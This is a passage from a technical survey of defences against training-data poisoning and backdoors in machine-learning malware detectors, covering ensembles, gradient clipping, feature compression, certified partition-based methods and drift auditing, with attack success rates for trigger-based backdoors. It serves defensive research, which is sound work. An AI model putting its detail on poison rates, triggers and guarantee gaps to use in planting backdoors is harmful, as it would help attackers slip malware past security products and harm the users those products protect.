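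Every model in the loop trains on all the files labelled malicious, because the method assumes a clean-label attacker, who poisons only goodware. That assumption fails if an attacker can change antivirus verdicts. Such an attacker might plant 100 altered copies of a malicious program that the engines now label benign. The copies might form a tight cluster with a high loss, and the method might catch them even though it wasn't designed for this attack. If the attacker instead gets copies of an honest company's program labelled malicious, the method puts those copies straight into the clean set without examining them. Severi and colleagues tested neither case.

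## Training so that undetected poison does less harm

None of the filters tested so far caught every kind of poison, so a company should expect some poisoned files to reach training. The methods in this section keep every file and can limit the damage by changing how the detector learns. Each works better against some kinds of poison than others, and some reduce accuracy too much for a security product.

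### Averaging models trained on random samples

Bagging trains many models, each on its own random draw of the training files, and combines their votes. In the standard version, each draw has as many files as the original set but allows repeats, so each model misses about 37% of the original files. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) argued in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* that poisoned samples are a type of outlier, so bagging should weaken their effect, especially if unusual samples are drawn less often. They tested this on a spam filter and a web intrusion detection system, and called the preliminary results very promising.

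A random draw changes the number of poisoned files a model is trained on but, on average, not their share. The table shows draws of three sizes, made without replacement, from a training set of 600,000 files.

| Files per model | Poisoned files per model, if the set has 6,000 | Models that see none | Poisoned files per model, if the set has 30 | Models that see none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 600 | 0% | 3 | 4% |
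| 6,000 | 60 | 0% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 600 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.03 | 97% |

With 6,000 poisoned files in the full set, about 1% of each model's training files are poisoned, whatever the size of the draw. Severi and colleagues explain that a backdoor forms when poisoned files are dense enough to outweigh the clean files around them. A random draw thins out both equally. The EMBER tests of cluster scoring give a rough idea of the result, because LightGBM was trained on a random tenth of the data. Without a defence, the attack success rate for the rare-value and mismatched triggers was 34.3% at a 1% poison rate and 98.67% at 4%. Voting can't remove a backdoor that most models in the ensemble have learned.

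*Density Boosts Everything* includes the closest test of bagging on malware data, using a random forest trained on the Contagio PDFs. A random forest is a bagged ensemble of decision trees that also limits each split to a random subset of features. With 200 poisoned files, or 1%, the attack success rate was 99.4% for a rare-value trigger and 99.2% for a blended one.

Training each model in an ensemble on a small random sample could help against very rare poison. Tian and colleagues needed only 30 poisoned files to backdoor a neural network trained on EMBER. If each model trained on 6,000 files, about three quarters of the samples would contain none of the 30, and the models trained on them could outvote the rest. But only about 3,000 files in each sample would be malicious, too few to include one from each of the 6,787 families in EMBER2024. Samples of 60,000 files would probably produce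 better detectors, but 96% of them would contain at least one poisoned file. In one of Tian and colleagues' experiments, a single poisoned file reduced detection of triggered malware to 0%.

Sampling submitters instead of files can leave many models free of poison if the attacker controls few accounts. If 1,000 accounts supply 600 files each, ten of them send only poison, and each model trains on the files of 50 random accounts, about 60% of the models would see no poison, although the full set holds 6,000 poisoned files. An attacker who spread the same files over 100 accounts would reach more than 99% of the models. A stricter design gives each file to only one model, which makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage, as the next section explains.

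### Giving less weight to files with a high loss

Trimming ignores the files with the highest loss in each round of training, and a softer version gives them less weight. Trimming is suited to catching flipped labels. If a model gives a malicious file labelled "benign" a 98% chance of being malware, the loss is −ln(0.02), or 3.9, and trimming removes the file. If a poisoned benign file is correctly labelled and the model gives it a 95% chance of being benign, the loss is only 0.05, so trimming keeps the file.

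Trimming the files with the highest loss can slightly help a clean-label attacker. Clean-label poison has a high loss only if the attacker chose goodware that resembles malware, and that loss falls once the model has learned the trigger. If trimming ignores 60,000 of 600,000 files and none of the 6,000 poisoned ones, the poison rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. The ignored files are also likely to include rare programs and new malware families, as with filters based on disagreement.

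Xu, Li and Deng (*Differential Training*, 2021) tested a related method, Co-Teaching, on Android malware. Co-Teaching trains two neural networks at once, and each learns only from the files on which the other has a low loss. The networks start from different random weights, so each can filter out some of the other's mistakes. Xu and colleagues flipped about 10% of the labels at random, then changed every label that differed from the trained networks' predictions. This removed 76% and 78% of the wrong labels in two data sets but only 22% in a third.

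Attackers don't choose labels at random. In the tests of antivirus manipulation described earlier, the attack still succeeded 82.1% of the time after loss-based filtering.

### Correcting labels during training

Wrong labels are common even without an attack. Xu and colleagues downloaded VirusTotal reports for 50,000 randomly chosen apps in 2016 and again in 2018, and more than 10% of the apps had a different label the second time. Their method, Differential Training, looks for wrong labels by comparing how two networks learn the same file:

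1. Train one network on the whole training set and a second, identical one on a small random subset.
2. For each file in the subset, record its loss in both networks after every pass through the data.
3. Run 13 outlier detectors on these records and take a majority vote.
4. Flip the label of each outlier with a probability of 50%.
5. Draw a new subset and repeat until the estimated share of wrong labels settles.

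The method relies on the loss falling faster for correctly labelled files than for mislabelled ones, and the second network makes this difference easier to see. In an experiment with 50,000 apps, the distance between the loss distributions of correctly and wrongly labelled apps was 0.003 in the network trained on the whole set and 0.010 in the one trained on the subset, but 0.044 when Xu and colleagues combined the two.

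They tested the method with three Android detectors after flipping about 10% of the labels. The F-score in the table is the F1 score.

| Detector | Wrong labels removed | F-score with wrong labels | F-score after correction | F-score with correct labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAC | 87% | 89.0% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 55 hours |
| Drebin | 83% | 73.2% | 84.4% | 93.3% | 63 hours |
| DeepRefiner | 65% | 91.4% | 93.4% | 93.6% | 102 hours |

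Performance recovered least on Drebin, probably because only 4.3% of its apps are malware. Flipping a tenth of the labels marked about 9,900 benign apps as malware, more than twice the number of real malicious apps in the training set, so even a small fraction of wrong labels left in place did a lot of damage.

The method can also introduce errors into clean data. It estimates the share of wrong labels as the share of files that the network misclassifies when they are left out of its training (cross-validation). If every label were correct and the network were 98% accurate, the method would assume that 2% of the labels were wrong and flip correct ones. In the main tests, it wrongly flipped 343 labels for SDAC, 605 for Drebin and 2,230 for DeepRefiner. Xu and colleagues report F-scores but no false positive rates.

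*MalWhiteout*, a later method, detects wrong labels with over 94% accuracy when 30% of all labels are wrong, and runs 70 to 249 times faster than the best earlier approach. If that accuracy covers all files, a method that flagged nothing would score 70%. According to *Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN Based Android Malware Detection* (2025), MalWhiteout handles random errors well but does worse on new malware variants that antivirus engines miss.

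Differential Training detects wrong labels, and a clean-label attack has none. If it flagged poisoned goodware anyway, it would relabel some of those files as malicious, and the detector might learn to treat the trigger as a sign of malware. That could weaken the backdoor, but Xu and colleagues did not test a clean-label attack.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights in small steps. For each file, the training software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the error on that file. It then averages the gradients over a batch of files to set the next step. A few poisoned files with very large gradients can therefore influence the network far more than the same number of typical files.

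DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect the privacy of training data, limits how much any one file can influence the model. It multiplies each file's gradient *g* by min(1, *C* ÷ ‖*g*‖), which shortens any gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*, and then adds random noise to the total. If a batch has one poisoned file with a gradient of length 10 and 99 clean files with gradients of length 0.5, setting *C* to 1 reduces the poisoned file's share of the total length from 17% to 2%.

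Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested the idea on two image datasets and one of shopping records. In one experiment, they added 100 pictures of dresses with a coat laid over them, labelled "dress", to 10,800 clean pictures. The poisoned pictures had larger gradients than the clean ones throughout training. The gap was wider when the team retrained an existing model that had already learned the clean pictures. This suggests clipping may matter more for a company that updates its detector than for one that trains a new detector each time.

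In tests by Hong and colleagues, DP-SGD halved the accuracy lost to random label-flipping and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned sample. It did little against one strong attack, which they consider unrealistic. Their results don't show how well DP-SGD would protect a malware detector.

Tian and colleagues did test DP-SGD on malware features, with rare-value triggers. The ranges cover three privacy settings.

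| Data set | Poisoned files | Triggered malware detected, normal training | Triggered malware detected, DP-SGD | Accuracy on clean files, normal training | Accuracy on clean files, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 30 | 0.02% | 96.3–100% | 99.3% | 85.7–86.0% |
| Android | 100 | 0.05% | 94.3–97.2% | 98.3% | 91.1–92.0% |
| EMBER, compressed | 2,000 | 41.5% | 96.8–99.7% | 99.2% | 81.1–82.4% |
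| Android, compressed | 300 | 4.3% | 92.6–95.9% | 98.2% | 91.6–91.7% |

DP-SGD nearly removed the backdoors, but it made the EMBER detector too inaccurate to use. Its accuracy was 86%, which means about 28,000 errors on the standard test set of 200,000 files, compared with about 1,400 after normal training. Tian and colleagues don't report how many of these errors were false alarms, but even if only a tenth were, the false positive rate would be about 2.8%. The detector may also catch more triggered malware partly because it labels more files malicious. Accuracy varied by less than 1.5 percentage points across privacy settings from very strict to very loose, so the amount of noise was probably not the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

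These attacks used few poisoned files, chosen because they were hard to classify. Clipping may be less effective against thousands of poisoned files that look like ordinary goodware, because their gradients need not be unusually large.

### Closing the sparse regions

The compression method that Tian and colleagues proposed merges rare feature values so that a trigger can't hide among them. Its drawback was that it discarded many features and reduced accuracy. Jianwen Tian and a partly new team improved it in *Density Boosts Everything*. Their version keeps more of the information:

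1. If the middle half of the files share one value of a feature, replace the most common value with 0 and all others with 1. The older method often erased such features.
2. Divide each remaining feature into segments and merge the sparse ones as before, but always with the emptier neighbour, stopping when two segments are left.
3. Combine values that are still too rare with rare values of other features, choosing pairs that seldom occur in the same file.

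The team also added density boosting, which trains the network on each file and on a copy with 1% to 15% of its features overwritten. The chance of picking a value is inversely proportional to its frequency. If a feature's three values occur in 70%, 20% and 10% of files, an overwritten feature takes these values with probabilities of about 9%, 30% and 61%. Rare values then appear in both malware and goodware, so the network is less likely to treat them as signs of either.

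This defence lowered the neural network's false positive rate on clean EMBER files from 0.44% to 0.38%, and the share of malware it missed from 0.96% to 0.64%. LightGBM had a false positive rate of 0.26% and missed 0.80% of malware. A company that switched from LightGBM to the defended network would catch more malware but raise about 1,200 more false alarms per million benign files.

The table gives the ASR when a rare-value trigger is in 1% of the goodware for EMBER and Android, and in 200 files for PDFs. The last column adds PAD, which trains the network on altered malware and uses a second network to reject files that look altered.

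| Data set | Ordinary network | Compression and density boosting | The same with PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 99.99% | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| PDFs | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Android | 99.1% | 91.5% | 16.6% |

Android features can only be 0 or 1, and just 0.1% of them appear in at least 1% of apps, so there is little to merge. PAD helped on the Android data, but on EMBER it rejected about 3% of files, or 30,000 per million, which a company would have to check some other way.

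The defence weakens when the attacker can poison more samples or control more features. With 10% of EMBER's goodware poisoned, the ASR rose to 50.4%. With 1% poisoned and 128 features under the attacker's control, it reached 93.6% for the rare-value trigger and almost 100% for the blended trigger. The team notes, however, that hashed features like these are hard to control in real programs.

Simply deleting sparse features works badly. Cutting EMBER to 287 features reduced accuracy, and 30 poisoned files with a four-feature trigger still produced an attack success rate of 96.2%.

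### Tree models and neural networks under the same poison

A decision tree compares each feature with a few thresholds, so it treats many different values alike and gets some of the benefit of compression without extra work. In tests by Severi and colleagues, LightGBM without a filter detected 59.4% of malware with the rare-value trigger, while EmberNN detected 41.0%. The two were almost equal against the blended trigger.

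Trees can also fail completely. On the PDF data, the random forest had an ASR above 99% for both triggers, slightly worse than the ordinary neural network. PDF files have only 135 features in this format, which may make it easier for a tree to pick up the trigger. Fewer of these defences apply to trees, because DP-SGD and density boosting, as tested here, work on neural networks.

Severi and colleagues found that more poison strengthened the backdoor in LightGBM but sometimes weakened it in EmberNN, a neural network. Tian and colleagues offer an explanation. They poisoned neural networks with between one and 10,000 files and found that adding typical goodware made the attack less effective, because many such files kept the network from giving the trigger much weight. The effect was smaller for files that were hard to classify. In a bagged ensemble of neural networks, the models trained on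 less poison could therefore end up with stronger backdoors, so a company should test the ensemble at several poison rates before relying on it.

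## Computing a guarantee against a bounded number of poisoned samples

A certified defence is a training method with a proof that the verdict on a given file cannot change if at most a stated number of training samples are poisoned. The proof doesn't depend on what the poisoned files look like, so it also covers triggers made of ordinary values, family-selective backdoors and false labels. Certified defences usually reduce accuracy because they limit the influence of any small group of files, and a detector learns about rare software from small groups of files.

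### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the simplest of these methods, known as DPA. It is an ensemble in which no two models share a training file:

1. Compute a hash of each training sample, divide it by *k* and use the remainder to assign the sample to one of *k* partitions.
2. Train one model on each partition.
3. Have every model classify the file being scanned.
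4. Return the label with the most votes. In a tie, return the label with the lower number.

If 0 stands for benign and 1 for malicious, a tie counts as benign.

The hash must depend only on the sample. If a company assigned files to partitions in order of arrival, one inserted file would shift every later file to a different partition and could change every model. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same files always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples in each partition and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each partition, which makes the models' mistakes less alike.

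Under these conditions, a poisoned file added to the training set enters exactly one partition. The other *k* − 1 models train on the same files with the same seeds, so they vote as they would have without the attack. Adding or deleting a file can therefore change at most one vote. Altering a training file counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one partition and the new version may enter another.

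The guarantee can break if the models share anything computed from the full training set. Levine and Feizi found this flaw in a published training recipe, which computed its normalisation constants from all the data even when it trained on a small part. A malware team that standardises features or selects the top 32 features would have to do so within each partition or on a trusted set.

### From the vote margin to a certified number

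Let *n*<sub>m</sub> be the number of models that vote malicious and *n*<sub>b</sub> the number that vote benign. In the worst case, *r* poisoned files turn *r* malicious votes into benign ones. The verdict stays malicious as long as

*n*<sub>m</sub> − *r* > *n*<sub>b</sub> + *r*,

so the certified number is the largest whole number below (*n*<sub>m</sub> − *n*<sub>b</sub>) ÷ 2. A benign verdict survives a tie, so its certified number is (*n*<sub>b</sub> − *n*<sub>m</sub>) ÷ 2, rounded down.

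Suppose 1,080 of 1,200 models classify a file as malicious and 120 classify it as benign. The margin is 960, and the certified number is 479. After 479 votes change, the count is 601 to 599, and the file is still classified as malicious. One more changed vote produces a tie, and the file is classified as benign.

The proof also applies when starting from a feed that may already be poisoned, which is all a company has. If the ensemble gives a file a certified number of 479 and the attacker planted no more than 479 files in the feed, an ensemble trained without those files would have given the same verdict. The company can calculate this number for every file it scans without knowing whether an attack took place.

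A guaranteed verdict can still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers backdoors only if the trigger does not already work without poisoned training data. If an ensemble trained on clean data would also classify the triggered malware as benign, the guarantee applies to that wrong verdict.

### The number of partitions for a malware detector

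With *k* models, the certified number cannot exceed *k* ÷ 2, even if the vote is unanimous. Certifying against 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of a training set of 600,000, therefore takes at least 12,000 partitions of at most 50 files each. If only a share *p* of the models vote correctly, certifying against *r* files takes about 2*r* ÷ (2*p* − 1) partitions. The table ignores the extra partition that a malicious verdict may need to avoid a tie.

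| Poisoned files | Share of the training set | Partitions, unanimous vote | Files in each | Partitions, 90% vote correctly | Files in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.005% | 60 | 10,000 | 75 | 8,000 |
| 600 | 0.1% | 1,200 | 500 | 1,500 | 400 |
| 1,500 | 0.25% | 3,000 | 200 | 3,750 | 160 |
| 6,000 | 1% | 12,000 | 50 | 15,000 | 40 |

At a 1% poison rate, each model would learn from about 25 malicious and 25 benign files, each described by more than 2,000 features. No model could learn more than 25 of the thousands of malware families. At 0.1%, each model would have about 250 malicious files, which is still very few.

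Levine and Feizi measured how small partitions reduce accuracy on two image collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the ensemble can still guarantee a correct answer for half the test images.

| Data set | Partitions | Images in each | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Changes tolerated for half the images |
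|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Voting makes up for weak models when the task is easy. On the photographs, adding partitions lowered both accuracy and the guarantee, because the votes were too divided to produce a wide margin. The EMBER results below are closer to the results on the photographs than to those on the digits.

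Using more partitions also slows learning about new malware. Ten samples of a new family were enough to help Arp and colleagues' detector, but in a 1,200-partition ensemble they would change at most ten votes, the same limit that applies to ten poisoned files. The models can still catch a new family if it resembles older malware, but a few samples could not overturn a wide benign majority. This limit follows from the proof, although none of the studies here measured its effect on learning new malware.

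### BagFlip

The earliest certified results on EMBER used random samples instead of fixed partitions. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning Attacks* proves that ordinary bagging already provides a guarantee. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) adds random noise to the sampled files by changing each feature to another value with a set probability, which hides small changes an attacker made. To defend against backdoors, it also adds this noise to the file being scanned.

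In BagFlip's threat model, the attacker can alter existing training files but cannot insert new ones. BagFlip tests an attacker who changes one feature per file and one who can rewrite files completely. It trains an ensemble of 1,000 neural networks, most of them on 300 EMBER files each. Certified accuracy is the share of test files that the ensemble classifies correctly with a guarantee that holds up to at least the stated poison rate.

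The table covers attacks with no trigger, in which the attacker can rewrite each poisoned file completely.

| Method | No poison | 0.05% (300 files) | 0.10% (600) | 0.15% (900) | 0.20% (1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 82.7% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 61.8% | 0% |
| Bagging, 280 files per model | 79.1% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 68.5% | 14.7% |
| BagFlip, 5% noise | 79.2% | 76.8% | 72.4% | 62.0% | 30.4% |
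| BagFlip, 10% noise | 78.2% | 70.8% | 63.2% | 41.2% | 11.6% |

Noise helped only at the highest rate. It was more useful against an attacker who can change one feature per file. In that case, BagFlip with 5% noise certified 57.4% of test files at 0.20%, compared with 14.7% for bagging with smaller samples. Every version misclassified at least 17% of the files, even with no poison to guard against.

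These guarantees don't cover backdoors. Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip can tolerate almost no backdoored files on EMBER. It produced useful backdoor guarantees on the Contagio PDFs, but for a one-feature trigger, whereas the PDF triggers that Severi and colleagues built used 30 features.

BagFlip's guarantee is also probabilistic, with 99.9% confidence in these tests. To keep that level, a company has to train a new set of models after a fixed number of predictions. That would be awkward for an antivirus product that scans files constantly.

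### PECAN

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) replaced the noise with an exact calculation. It divides the training files as DPA does, and applies evasion certification to each network when scanning a file. This technique calculates limits on a network's output over every change an attacker could make to the file, such as any change to three features. The network's vote counts if its verdict is the same for all of these changes; otherwise the network abstains.

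The proof assumes that the attacker can flip the vote of every abstaining network and of one additional network per poisoned file. Let *N*<sub>1</sub> be the certified votes for malicious, *N*<sub>2</sub> the certified votes for benign and *N*<sub>3</sub> the abstentions. The certified number for a malicious verdict is

(*N*<sub>1</sub> − *N*<sub>2</sub> − *N*<sub>3</sub> − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down.

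With 2,400 malicious votes, 100 benign votes and 500 abstentions, this gives 899.

The EMBER test used an explanation-guided backdoor with a three-feature trigger and a poison rate of 0.1%. The team trained 3,000 networks on about 200 files each. They treated each poisoned file as an alteration, which counts as two changes, so 600 poisoned files meant 1,200 changes. About 2,700 of the 3,000 networks then had to agree before PECAN would return a verdict, and the file in the example above would not get one. If the attacker could only submit new files, the same 600 files would count as 600 changes, and a company could use a threshold of about 2,100 networks.

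The table shows the results on malware with the trigger and on ordinary test files. "No verdict" means the method could not prove its answer. FPA is a certified defence that trains each model on a different group of features instead of a different group of files.

| Method | Triggered malware passed as benign | Triggered malware detected | Triggered malware, no verdict | Ordinary files classified correctly | Ordinary files, no verdict |
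|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2% | 32.8% | | 98.4% | |
| Isolation forest | 28.7% | 71.3% | | 94.2% | |
| HDBSCAN | 63.5% | 36.5% | | 98.1% | |
| Spectral signatures | 67.1% | 32.9% | | 98.1% | |
| DPA | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 5.2% |
| FPA | 0.7% | 34.3% | 65.0% | 76.4% | 23.4% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% | 56.4% |
| PECAN, always giving a verdict | 25.5% | 74.5% | | 89.2% | |

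PECAN reduced the share of triggered malware that passed as benign from 67.2% to 2.2%, but it did so by withholding verdicts, and it detected slightly less of the triggered malware than the undefended network. The benefit therefore depends on what a company does with files that get no verdict. If the company lets them run, about 70% of the triggered malware gets through, as it would without a defence. If the company blocks them, it also blocks a lot of ordinary software, since PECAN gave no verdict on 56.4% of ordinary test files. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending files without a verdict to a fallback system or human review, and warn that an attacker could deliberately cause abstentions.

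The 2.2% is consistent with the proof because clean training would also have produced any wrong verdict that has a large enough guarantee. The poison therefore probably did not cause those misses.

The same reasoning explains DPA's poor result. DPA gave a guaranteed benign verdict to 33.9% of the triggered malware, so an ensemble trained on clean data would have missed those files too. DPA probably misses some of them even without the trigger, since it also misclassified 15.7% of ordinary files. The trigger itself may have fooled the rest. A network trained on only 200 files can be easy to fool by changing three features, even if none of those 200 files were poisoned.

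FPA did better than PECAN on this test. A trigger of three features can affect at most three of FPA's models, because only one model uses each feature. However, FPA's guarantee doesn't cover attackers who change labels or insert training files, for example by submitting new files to a malware feed.

When PECAN always gave a verdict, with no guarantee, the attack success rate against it was 25.5%, compared with 28.7% for isolation forest. The difference may be chance, because the isolation forest figure is an average over five runs with a standard error of 8.7 points. Isolation forest was about five points more accurate on ordinary files. The explanation-based cleaning method of *Make Data Reliable* left the attack success rate at 63.6%. Zhang and colleagues think the filters struggled because there was so little poison to find.

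PECAN tolerates much less poison with fewer partitions. Another EMBER experiment, with a one-feature trigger, used 200 and 400 partitions. The certified number can't exceed 100 and 200 respectively, or 50 and 100 altered files. Training was practical at that size, taking 1.3 hours for the 200 networks and 0.6 hours for the 400.

### Guarantees that count sources or months

An attacker can often submit more files easily, so Wang and Feizi (2023) propose limiting an attack by time rather than by number of samples in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*. The *earliness* of an attack is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its *duration* is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last. Their guarantee allows any number of poisoned samples within limits on these times. It assumes that an attacker can choose when to submit a file but cannot set its recorded date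 directly. For malware, that means using the first-seen date, not the compile time.

Their method, temporal aggregation, trains one new model in each period on the data of the last *n* periods, and takes a majority vote of the latest *k* models. An attack that began within the last *τ* periods can affect only the newest *τ* models. An attack that lasted *τ* periods can affect at most *τ* + *n* − 1 models, because each period's data is used to train *n* models.

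Suppose a malware team trains a model each month on the last three months of files and classifies new files by majority vote of the latest 25 models. If all 25 classify a file as malicious, an attacker would have to change 13 votes to get it classified as benign. The verdict therefore holds against any attack that began within the last 12 months, and against any earlier attack that lasted no more than ten. The method takes little compute to maintain because the team trains only one new model a month.

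But the same arithmetic slows the response to new malware. If older models classify a new family as benign, 13 monthly updates must pass before a majority of models has trained on it. A security company probably could not accept that delay, so it might use such an ensemble only as a second opinion alongside a detector trained on recent data. Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, where the categories also changed over time, but its accuracy on malware is unknown.

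Partitioning by source fits malware feeds better. DPA's hash can be any deterministic function of a sample, so if each sample's record includes its submitter, a company can hash the submitter's name. All the files from one account then go to the same partition, so that account can change only one vote, however many files it sends. This application to malware is an inference from DPA's proof, and the studies discussed here did not test it.

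Certifying against corrupted accounts can take far fewer partitions than certifying against individual files. Suppose an attacker uses ten accounts to send the 6,000 poisoned files in the earlier example. Certifying against ten corrupted accounts takes 21 partitions if the vote is unanimous, or about 25 if 90% of the models vote correctly. With 25 partitions, each model would train on about 24,000 files, compared with 40 files per model when certifying against 6,000 separate files.

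The proof holds for sources only if each partition depends only on its own sources. If a company removes duplicates by keeping the first copy it received, an attacker could submit a known program before another source does, which would remove it from that source's partition. Keeping one copy per source avoids this. Someone who manipulates a labelling service can also affect every partition at once. An attacker with 13 accounts could defeat the 25-model ensemble, so, as with caps, it is better to partition by certificate or paying customer than by account.

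A company can also add its trusted set to every partition without weakening the proof, as long as the attacker cannot change the trusted files. This would help most when a partition is small or contains little malware.

### Whether the accuracy loss rules out certified methods

Severi and colleagues (2024) argue that certified defences reduce a model's usefulness too much for security products, which have hard limits on false positives. They also argue that many security applications have too few malicious samples to divide among hundreds of partitions. They illustrate the problem with DPA on CIFAR-10, where 250 partitions protect half the images against only nine changes. Levine and Feizi's own figure for 250 partitions is only five.

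The EMBER results support this objection at poison rates around 0.1%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* repeats a claim that the original EMBER model detects more than 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate below 1%. DPA misclassified 15.7% of ordinary files in the PECAN tests. If half the test set is malware and DPA had a false positive rate of 1%, it would have missed at least 30% of the malware. The results reported for BagFlip and PECAN also include accuracy but not false positive rates, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

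A company could reduce false alarms by requiring more than a simple majority of votes before it calls a file malicious, but this would also reduce protection against backdoors. If the requirement is *T* votes and a file gets *n*<sub>m</sub>, a malicious verdict holds against up to *n*<sub>m</sub> − *T* poisoned files. With 1,200 partitions and a unanimous vote, a simple majority requirement tolerates about 600 poisoned files, but an 80% requirement (960 votes) tolerates only 240. Tolerating 600 with the 80% requirement would take 3,000 partitions of 200 files each, and the smaller partitions would probably cause new errors.

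Better learning from small samples could reduce the loss. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is correct, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the learner that needs the least data. Further improvement would then have to come mostly from the models. Levine and Feizi tested a version of DPA for false labels in which every model also uses features learned from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 89.0%. But that version assumes the images are clean, so it gives no guarantee against clean-label poisoning. A malware team could learn features from verified files instead, if it had enough of them.

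Another reply is that the proofs are too pessimistic, because DPA assumes that a single poisoned file is enough to change a model's vote, when many models would withstand several. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each network can tolerate and uses the result to prove a larger guarantee. With robust networks, an ensemble with few partitions did better than one with very many, and using fewer partitions would leave more training files for each model. The method covers only false labels and very wide networks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) instead reuses each sample in several models according to a fixed plan, but Severi and colleagues call the improvement over DPA modest.

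Partitioned ensembles may also resist real attacks better than they are guaranteed to. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an ensemble of 20 models after an attacker manipulated 10% of the training data. For one small language model, the attack success rate fell from 9–47% to at most 3%. On malware, however, PECAN without its guarantee still let 25.5% of triggered samples through, and five-part DPA barely reduced the antivirus-label attack described earlier.

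The same shortage of data per model arises in other fields. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which studies models that classify items in a network, recovers much of the accuracy lost to partitioning by having the models train one another. Accuracy returned to 70–80% in most cases when the attacker could change only labels. When the attacker could also change the links between items, the smaller data sets were too sparse for more than about ten partitions, and the guarantee covered hardly any attacks.

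The objection is weakest for very small attacks, which are also the hardest for filters to find. Zhang and colleagues argue that certified and empirical defences complement each other, because a guarantee against small amounts of poison forces an attacker to plant more, which is easier to detect. Certifying against the 30 poisoned files that Tian and colleagues used on EMBER takes 60 to 75 partitions, which leaves at least 8,000 training files per model, far more than the 200 in the PECAN test. Certifying against the roughly 100 poisoned apps in the family-selective attack takes at least 200 partitions, each with about 500 apps, of which only about 50 would be malware. The training data would include only about 32 Mobisec apps, so at most about 32 of the 200 models would train on one.

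A company could test the 75-partition case with little compute by training 75 LightGBM models on separate parts of EMBER and measuring how much malware the ensemble catches at a false positive rate of 0.1%. None of the certification studies discussed here reports that figure.

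## Auditing a retrained detector for poisoning and concept drift

Poison can get past both filters and robust training, so a company should check each retrained detector before release. This is difficult because concept drift can look like poisoning. Suppose a company adds a month of new files and finds an unfamiliar cluster among them, several features that matter far more to the retrained model, and thousands of files whose verdicts have changed. A new malware family, a new compiler or a poisoning attack could cause all three.

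A company that mistakes drift for poison deletes the files its detector most needs to learn from, and the reverse mistake leads it to train on poisoned files. *Trident* (2026) reports that the predominant remedy for drift is to have experts label new samples and then retrain the detector on them, and that the samples are often chosen because they are unlike the training data. This makes the reverse mistake more likely, because poisoned files with odd feature values would be among the first chosen.

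### Kinds of drift

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, separate three kinds of change:

- In covariate shift, some feature values become more or less common, for example because programs call different system functions.
- In label shift, the balance between malware and goodware changes.
- In concept drift proper, the same features come to mean something else, for example because a new malware family has the feature values of ordinary goodware.

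Security researchers usually call all three concept drift, because it is hard to tell how much of a detector's error comes from each. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) adds that a new compiler version or library update can change a program's features without changing its purpose.

Clean-label poisoning looks like covariate shift at first, because a certain combination of feature values becomes more common among correctly labelled goodware. The relationship between that combination and the label changes only later, when the attacker releases malware that carries it.

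### How drift detectors score a file

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad et al., 2017) compares each new file with earlier files of the class that the detector predicts for it. It scores how poorly a file fits a class. For a random forest, this score can be the share of trees that vote for the other class. The file's p-value for a class is the share of earlier files in that class that fit at least as poorly.

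Suppose a detector calls a file benign, and only 30 of 1,000 earlier benign files fit that class as badly or worse. The file's p-value for the benign class, called its *credibility*, is 0.03. If its p-value for malware is 0.01, its *confidence* is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The high confidence means that the file isn't like known malware, but the low credibility means that it isn't much like known goodware either. Transcend rejects predictions that fall below a threshold for the class, so that an analyst can examine the files. Barbero and colleagues later greatly reduced the computation the method needs.

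Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, measure distance instead. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original features from them. A second training goal pulls files of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. CADE then scores a new file in four steps:

1. Find the centre of each class and the distance *d* from the new file to that centre.
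2. Take the median distance *m* of the training files in the class from the same centre.
3. Calculate the spread, *b* × the median of |*d*<sub>j</sub> − *m*| over the training files *j*, where *b* is a constant.
4. Divide |*d* − *m*| by the spread. If the result is above 3.5 for every class, the file is drifting.

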